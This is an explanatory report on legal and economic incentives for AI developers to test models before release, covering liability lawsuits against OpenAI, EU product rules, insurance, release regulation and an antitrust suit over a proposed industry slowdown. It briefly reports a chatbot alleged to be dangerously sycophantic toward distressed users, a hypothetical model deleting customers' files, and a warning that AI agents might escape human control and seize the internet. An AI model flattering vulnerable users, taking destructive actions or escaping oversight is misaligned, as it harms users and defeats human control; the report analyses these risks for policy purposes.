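In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care, under which a firm should take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. The café owner who saves $10 on grit and exposes passers-by to $50 of expected harm fails that test, and would owe the whole $5,000 to someone who fell.

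For a foundation model, those figures are rarely available, so a developer may instead point out that its rivals didn't test for any longer than it did. That is relevant evidence but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either. If every developer cuts testing because of a race, a court can still find that they all tested too little.

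Under strict product liability, a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. In California, if the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Strict liability can therefore punish poor testing without requiring a jury to decide how long the tests should have lasted.

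Developers argue that product liability rules don't apply to chatbots because a chatbot is a service. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products or services. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling in Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling let the claims continue but did not establish that the chatbot was defective.

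A developer that persuades a court its model is a service rather than a product could still be liable for negligence, which applies to services as well. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 as the provider of a professional service, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when someone used it to conduct a lawsuit.

#### The difficulty of proving cause

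Suppose 100 people a year would suffer some harm anyway, and a defective chatbot raises the number to 150. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The chance that the chatbot caused any one of the 150 injuries is one in three. Without better evidence, all 150 people would lose if they sued, and the developer would pay nothing for the 50 injuries its chatbot caused. If the defect raised the number to 250, the chance would be 60 per cent, and all 250 could win, including the 100 whom the chatbot did not harm.

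Chat logs can improve on those averages by showing what a model told a particular person. Families suing OpenAI have such logs, while a patient whose hospital deleted the recording of an appointment has no such record. But the logs don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, or which part of the training produced an answer. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei as saying that developers don't know precisely why a model makes its choices. A victim who has to propose a safer design may struggle to do so when the developer can't explain the existing one.

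A lawsuit can be expensive even for a developer that wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, notes that defendants may have to hand over records of design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial. Records of thorough tests help show reasonable care, but they can also give the victim evidence, as training data can. Negligence law discourages developers from skipping tests to avoid creating such evidence, because they can be liable for dangers that a careful firm would have discovered, as well as those they knew about.

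### The lawsuits against OpenAI

#### Raine and the other families

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the parents sue under both strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn users.

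Seven more suits followed that November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

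OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. In a Raine filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it also contends that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death, if anything can be called the cause. No court has decided whether GPT-4o was defective, whether it caused his death or whether longer testing would have prevented it.

Adam died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update that it soon withdrew. The Raines' case therefore depends on how earlier versions behaved, and OpenAI's admission that it should not have released the update does not settle it.

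In a related case, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to facing two parallel lawsuits over the same events. The judge found the suits different enough to continue but did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible.

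#### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI brought forward the GPT-4o launch to beat Google, "making proper safety testing impossible", and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

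The hurried week of testing covered only catastrophic risks, whereas Florida's main examples of harm are suicides, violence and delusions. To link the rushed testing to these harms, the state would have to show that, with a later launch, OpenAI would have tested how the model treats people in distress and would have acted on the results.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI also said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings to seek real-world support. Victims of one of those shootings, at Florida State University, have sued separately in federal court. OpenAI argued in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A month later it added that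 chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

Florida has an easier claim to prove than the families do. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by falsely saying that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. For that claim, the state can focus on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true, without proving that a shorter test killed anyone. Eight more states sued on 14 October with similar claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Those states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of OpenAI's testing.

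Deception claims are a flawed incentive for safety testing because a developer can avoid them by promising less. If it publishes nothing about its tests, there is no statement about them to prove false.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the size of any penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $1 million, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 100 deceptive statements, but $10 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million Floridian users. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke Florida's law or how many times.

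#### California

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns harm during testing. The state alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It brings one claim under its Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by supplying little beyond public information and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

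OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point is partly right, since other developers have had similar incidents, but tugboat owners without radios could also have argued that others in their industry had the same problem.

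California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 reported incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total about $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI violated the law or created a nuisance.

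A victory for California would make careless testing more expensive without raising the cost of releasing a poorly tested model. That should lead developers to isolate and monitor their tests better. But if courts punished laboratory accidents but rarely punished harm after release, a developer could also save money by running fewer dangerous tests.

#### The federal inquiry

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can obtain an order, and the company faces larger penalties if it then breaks that order.

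### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear how far the rules covered software. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Models on sale by then stay under the old rules unless the developer later modifies them substantially.

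| Subject | Old directive | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Unclear | Covers software, including AI and cloud services |
| Free, open-source software | Unclear | Exempt if the supplier is not acting commercially |
| Psychological injury | Depended on national law | Covers medically recognised harm |
| Company records | Depended on national procedure | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible |
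| Changes after sale | The maker could argue that the defect arose later | The maker remains responsible for updates it controls |

The victim still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the new evidence rules make this easier. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose what the court orders, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can then try to disprove the presumption.

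These rules should help a patient harmed by a faulty discharge letter. The patient could sue the company that made the software and, in some cases, the developer of the defective model in it. Each would be liable for the whole injury, so neither could defeat the claim just by blaming the other, and they would have to divide the cost between themselves.

A developer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the developer knew, so a developer that skipped a published test could not plead ignorance of what the test would have found. But a new model may fail in a way that no existing test could reveal, and its victims might then receive nothing. Member states can choose to remove the defence, so liability may differ between them.

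The directive also leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as money lost on bad tax advice. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people bring negligence claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could solve the problem of the firm with assets of 3. Suppose the law required the firm to insure against the full charge of 5. An untested release has a one in five chance of costing 5, so an insurer that checked the firm's testing would ask for a premium of at least 1.0 before such a release, and almost nothing after a perfect test. The firm would then earn at most 0.6 from releasing now and about 0.8 from testing first, so it would test.

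If an insurer can't tell whether a firm tested its model, it has to charge the same premium either way. Testing then doesn't lower the firm's premium, so the firm releases early. Shavell argued in 1986 that compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. An insurer of foundation models would need the kind of access that the AI evaluator METR has only recently obtained.

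Insurers have been wary of covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them at that point. A defect in a widely used foundation model could cause losses at many companies at once, and an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not a fault that caused 10,000 losses at once.

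Some insurers sell cover for poor performance by AI tools. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out if an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy rewards testing, since the insurer examines the tool before setting a price. But it mainly protects the deployer, and it puts pressure on the developer only if deployers choose models that are cheaper to insure.

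AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. American nuclear operators have roughly $16 billion available for a single accident through insurance and a shared fund, both required by law. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A firm that insures itself has a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay.

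### Whether customers and investors punish unsafe releases

A firm's concern for its reputation protects its customers better than it protects strangers. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices changed when British financial regulators punished companies. On average, the damage to a firm's reputation cost shareholders almost nine times as much as the penalty. But firms suffered this reputational damage only when the misconduct hurt people who dealt with them, such as customers and investors.

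In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly also found that American polluters' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so reputation added little to the loss. If investors treat AI developers the same way, a model that deletes customers' files will damage its developer's reputation, but one that helps someone harm a stranger may cost the developer little beyond what a court awards.

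There is little direct evidence on how much bad publicity hurts AI companies. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in April 2025. By that October, after the Raines had sued, it had more than 800 million. Investors did not abandon the company either. According to an August 2026 report cited by the Los Angeles Times, California had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in AI that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures rule out a mass exodus but not a smaller penalty, since OpenAI might have grown faster without the bad publicity.

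Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023, after a factual error appeared in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot. Investors may have been punishing a careless launch, but they may also have concluded that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. In that case, Google's managers would have learned from the loss to move faster.

Cruise suffered more from its 2023 robotaxi crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. But the crash is a poor test of whether passengers would have left, because California suspended Cruise's driverless permits before passengers had much chance to decide.

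## Requiring tests and agreeing to slow down

A government can set conditions for releasing a foundation model, as California does with permits for driverless cars. Developers can also agree among themselves to slow down. Both measures restrict the release itself, whereas liability makes an early release more expensive.

| Remedy | Effect on a race | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | No firm can gain by releasing a model that fails | Someone has to define and measure a pass |
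| Fixed waiting period | Everyone releases later, usually in the same order | Developers may not use the time to test |
| Approval in stages | The first firm to finish gets only a small trial | A regulator has to judge the results |
| Agreement among developers | No firm has to fear that a rival will go first | Firms may break it, and it may be illegal |

### A minimum standard

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, compares three of these remedies and a tax. In its setup, two firms each develop a model whose quality after t units of time is 1 − e^(−t), which rises from 0 towards 1. Better models do less harm. A firm's payoff is its model's quality multiplied by its market share, discounted by about 10 per cent for each unit of time before release. The first firm to release gets 70 per cent of the market.

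A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, when quality is 91 per cent. A firm with a rival could let the rival release first, then release at 2.40 itself and earn 0.21 from its 30 per cent share. Releasing first becomes equally attractive at 0.38, when quality is only 32 per cent, so competition brings the first release forward to that point.

Society would do best if both firms released at time 2.64, when quality reaches 93 per cent. A ban on releasing models below that quality would achieve this, because by then neither firm gains from waiting longer, so both release as soon as they meet the standard. A tax equal to the harm would delay the first release only until 0.78, because firms would still be rewarded for going first.

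No single number measures the safety of a real model, so a regulator would have to choose particular tests, and developers might then train their models to pass those tests. Qi notes that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for technical standards under the EU's AI Act. Until such a standard exists, a rule requiring developers to meet it can only delay them.

Somebody also has to check the results. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied a market in which developers must hire a licensed private evaluator and the government helps to pay for it. A bounty for each unsafe model caught, though the obvious form of payment, can fail to reward good evaluators. If developers can see that an evaluator is good, they behave carefully, so it has no unsafe models to catch.

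Suppose good testing tools cost an evaluator $1 million, and the bounty is $2 million. If the evaluator buys the tools, it deters everyone, so it collects no bounty and loses $1 million. Evaluators therefore don't buy them. Bova and colleagues recommend paying evaluators every time unless the government discovers that they missed something. With a $2 million payment, an evaluator that buys the tools earns $1 million. One that doesn't buy them keeps the full $2 million unless the government discovers what it missed. For the scheme to work, the government has to discover more than half of the missed defects, so it needs its own testers.

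### A fixed waiting period

Under a fixed wait, a developer must wait a set time after declaring its model finished before it can release it. Qi assumes that the developer can't change the model during the wait, just as a company can't reformulate a drug while the FDA reviews it. According to Qi, firms respond by declaring their models finished sooner. With a wait of 0.19, they stop improving the model at 0.19 instead of 0.38 and still release it at 0.38, but its quality is only 17 per cent. Qi concludes that any fixed wait leaves society worse off than no rule.

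That conclusion does not follow from Qi's own equations. The wait postpones income by the same amount whether a firm goes first or second, so it doesn't change which is better. A firm that stopped at 0.19 would earn about 0.12 by going first but 0.21 by letting its rival go first, so neither firm would stop that early. The first would stop at 0.38, as it would without the rule, and the public would get the same model a little later.

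Qi also expects a wait to improve quality if developers can keep working on the model during it. But such a developer has no reason to finish the model before declaring it finished. It could declare the model finished at 0.19 and release it at 0.38, as it would without the rule.

| Rule | First firm stops improving its model at | It releases at | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 32% |
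| Wait of 0.19, according to Qi | 0.19 | 0.38 | 17% |
| Wait of 0.19, solving Qi's equations again | 0.38 | 0.57 | 32% |
| The same wait, with changes allowed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 32% |
| Minimum quality of 93% | 2.64 | 2.64 | 93% |

Qi also errs in having both firms release at 0.38 and split the market, which would earn each 0.15. Either could earn 0.21 by holding back, so one would release and the other would wait. This error affects Qi's estimates of total harm, but a short wait still wouldn't lower the quality of the first release.

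A wait could still lead firms to rush if it made going first more valuable. For example, if a regulator reviewed one model at a time, the second developer would have to queue. If that raised the first firm's share from 70 to 80 per cent, the first firm would stop improving its model at 0.20, with quality of 18 per cent. A regulator can avoid this by reviewing models in parallel.

Some freezing is necessary in any case, because test results apply only to the version tested. A regulator could let the developer repair defects during the wait and require new tests of whatever the repair might affect. China may provide evidence on the effects of freezing. Qi writes that generative AI services there have had to pass a security assessment before release since August 2023, but gives no data on whether the models became worse.

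The larger weakness of a fixed wait is that it doesn't require anyone to test. In the two-firm example, banning release in the first period would raise each firm's payoff from 0.34 to 0.44. The gain comes from both firms running a good test while they wait, but a real developer might spend that time on marketing instead.

### Approval in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a regulator that first either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the model. The regulator acts on its own estimate of the risk, so it doesn't need to know whether the developer is too optimistic. It would need to know that to set the right tax.

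The size of the trial matters. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of being unsafe. In each period, a safe model is worth 2 to society if everyone uses it, and an unsafe one does harm of 30. Without more information, the model is too dangerous to release, since its average harm of 6 exceeds its average benefit of 1.6. Suppose also that the chance of learning about the risk is the square root of the share of people in the trial, and that the results settle whether the model is safe. The trade-off is then as follows.

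| Share of people in the trial | Average loss during the trial | Chance of learning whether the model is safe | Average gain afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.16 | +0.12 |
| 3% | 0.13 | 17% | 0.28 | +0.15 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 32% | 0.51 | +0.07 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 100% | 4.40 | 100% | 1.60 | −2.80 |

A trial with about 3 per cent of people is best here. A developer that put the risk at 1 in 100 and expected to pay for a tenth of the harm would release the model to everyone.

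In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues instead found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and they favoured testing combined with liability. The later result depends on a regulator that can control the size of the trial and act on what it learns. A trial may also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, so liability would still be useful after approval.

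Financial regulators already use limited trials of new products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. Developers of foundation models sometimes start with small groups of users too, but competition discourages it. Qi predicts that developers will release models in fewer and shorter stages when being first is worth more, because every week with a small group gives a rival time to catch up. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage.

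*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes stages that start much earlier, based on the American system for certifying aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. Approval would come with conditions on how the developer releases the model and monitors it afterwards.

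Starting before training matters because many of the known incidents involved models that developers were using internally, and a regulator that acted only at release would be too late for those. But the list of requirements would be hard to write, because nobody knows all the ways a general-purpose model can cause harm, whereas engineers know what makes a wing fail. *Certified Safe* includes both writing the list and finding reliable experiments for each item among its five main challenges.

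#### Deadlines for the regulator

Slow regulators hold back good products, so governments often give them deadlines. From 1938, American drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new drug, and the limit rose to 180 days in 1962. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and the agency accepted new targets for review speed.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA made many of its decisions in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs it approved at other times, those it approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's strongest warning.

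Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed the data. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so their reviews would end closer to the deadline even if the deadline did no harm. Still, the study suggests that requiring approval can shift the pressure to rush from the company to the regulator. A safer rule would let the regulator extend a review if it gives a specific reason, and would fund enough staff to make extensions uncommon.

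### What the law requires before release

A law can require developers to test their models, publish information about them, or both. Requiring publication helps buyers compare developers but may still let each developer decide how much testing is enough.

| Law or order | Testing before release | Publishing and reporting | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Required, including attacks by testers | Summary of training data, and reports of serious incidents to officials | Not required |
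| California's SB 53 | Developers must follow their own published plans | Safety plan, a report with each new model, and incident reports to the state | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for incident reports | Not required |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | No public report required | Not formally required |

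The EU imposes the clearest duty to test. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic (very large-scale) risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Qi reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 such models from 12 developers by mid-2025. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find and protect the models from theft. But the Act sets no score that a model must reach. The AI Office can step in later, as it can when training-data summaries are missing.

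In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, until as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal would not delay foundation-model developers' duty to test.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that focuses on disclosure. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

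SB 53 requires slightly more than the disclosure Qi describes, because a developer must run any test it promises in its plan. The law also makes large developers publish a plan, so they can no longer avoid deception claims like Florida's by publishing nothing. But the developer writes its own plan and can weaken it later if it publishes the change with a reason. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large developer might earn back in hours by releasing early.

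SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that occasionally puts the wrong dose in a discharge letter would probably fall outside that definition, even if the errors eventually harmed hundreds of patients.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it does not yet govern any release.

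The federal order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access and disclaims any licensing requirement. But the government has gone further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

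When officials can stop a release without a published standard, developers have a reason to stay on good terms with them but less reason to run any particular test, because nobody outside the government knows which result officials would accept.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have made voluntary promises where the law leaves gaps. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, subject to the conditions described earlier. Such a clause makes a promise easier to keep, because the company does not have to lose customers to a careless rival. But it also means that one careless release can let every other firm with such a clause lower its safeguards. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards in a given year,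 the chance that at least one did so would be 41 per cent.

Anthropic had made a firmer promise, to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while rivals carried on "wouldn't actually help anyone". Competitive pressure was already visible in late 2025, when four leading developers released new models between 12 and 24 November. In December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks.

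Qi treats Anthropic's decision as direct confirmation that companies abandon their promises under competition. Kaplan's explanation supports that reading, but a company can drop a promise and still hold back a model. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from general release until June, and OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In February, outsiders lost a published commitment they could hold Anthropic to.

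In Qi's analysis, a firm's promise changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival can see when the firm breaks it and breaking it hurts the firm. Rivals can easily see whether a firm has delayed a release, but not whether it has skipped half of its planned tests, so a promise about testing needs an outside evaluator to confirm that the tests took place.

### The proposal to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees from several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is useful evidence because the signatories were describing their own industry, but it concerned the pace of research and doesn't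 show that any company shortened its product tests.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay about "pacing the frontier", urging the leading companies to slow down together and strengthen their safety measures. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports his warning that large numbers of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety.

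Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with the proposal the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or a new law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

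In the two-firm example, a mutual promise could end the race if the first mover would keep 70 per cent of the later market. If it would keep 80 per cent, the promise would need enforcement. Public agreement with an essay doesn't provide that, so the companies would have to agree on what counts as slowing down, let someone check that they are doing it and accept a penalty for cheating.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". Chinese state media objected because Amodei had also written that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen America's lead. China Daily commented that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Leaving China out is also a practical problem, because developers outside an agreement could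 overtake those inside it.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They seek three times their losses and an order to stop the alleged agreement, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

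The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

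The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The subscribers rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The statements are therefore easy to prove, but they may not amount to an agreement. The companies can answer that four executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models since September. Those releases would also make it harder for the subscribers to show a loss.

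A safety motive may not protect an actual agreement on pace from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The subscribers similarly say that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

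Cooperation on safety is much easier to defend under antitrust law when each company remains free to choose its own release date. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites 2014 federal guidance that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but cautions that the guidance may not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

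| What developers do together | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share details of a new jailbreak | Low |
| Develop a common method for running a test | Fairly low, if each developer decides how to use the results |
| Refuse to release models that fail a common test | Higher, especially if the test shuts out smaller rivals |
| Agree on release dates or a slower pace | Highest |

Sharing tests would help with rushed testing by lowering the cost of thorough testing for everyone, and it carries little legal risk. But it wouldn't remove the reward for releasing first. Developers that want to remove that reward could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

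The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration. The subscribers opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but did not decide whether there was an unlawful agreement.

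In November, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit with the opposite aim against the same four companies and Meta in a California state court. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and want a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. A developer could therefore be sued for slowing down with its rivals or for failing to slow down. A legal standard that applied to every developer would reduce both risks, because companies would be obeying the law instead of a private agreement.

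### Objections to slowing releases

#### Protecting large firms

AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

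Compulsory tests can burden small developers more than large ones. If testing costs $10 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it on the tests, while one with revenue of $20 million spends half. To limit this burden, California applies its main duties only to large developers, and the EU bases its duties on the computing power used in training. Both rules could miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Public money for testing would be better for such firms, because it lowers their costs without excusing them from the tests.

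Having fewer competitors might reduce the rush. If a third firm joined the race in Qi's model, the first release would come earlier, at 0.17 instead of 0.38, and its quality would fall from 32 to 16 per cent. But Qi assumes that the first firm keeps 70 per cent of the market however many rivals follow, which probably exaggerates the effect. Protecting a few developers from competition to allow more time for testing would also have a serious drawback, because it would give them more economic and political power.

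#### Pushing releases abroad

A developer can release first in a country with no rules. If the regulated country makes up a fifth of the market, the developer can still seek its head start in the other four-fifths, so the rule removes only a small part of the reward for rushing. People in the unregulated countries would also be the first to find the defects.

A rule like the EU's covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. This gives regulators of a large market some influence over developers elsewhere, especially if those developers would rather sell one version than several. That influence is weakest over downloadable weights, which people can copy across borders within hours of a release.

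#### Delaying the benefits

Waiting delays a model's benefits even when it prevents harm. In the earlier single-firm example, delaying a model with a 10 per cent risk left society worse off by 0.8. A fixed waiting period would impose that loss for every fairly safe model, while a minimum standard lets a developer release its model as soon as it passes. Staged approval lets some people benefit during the trial.

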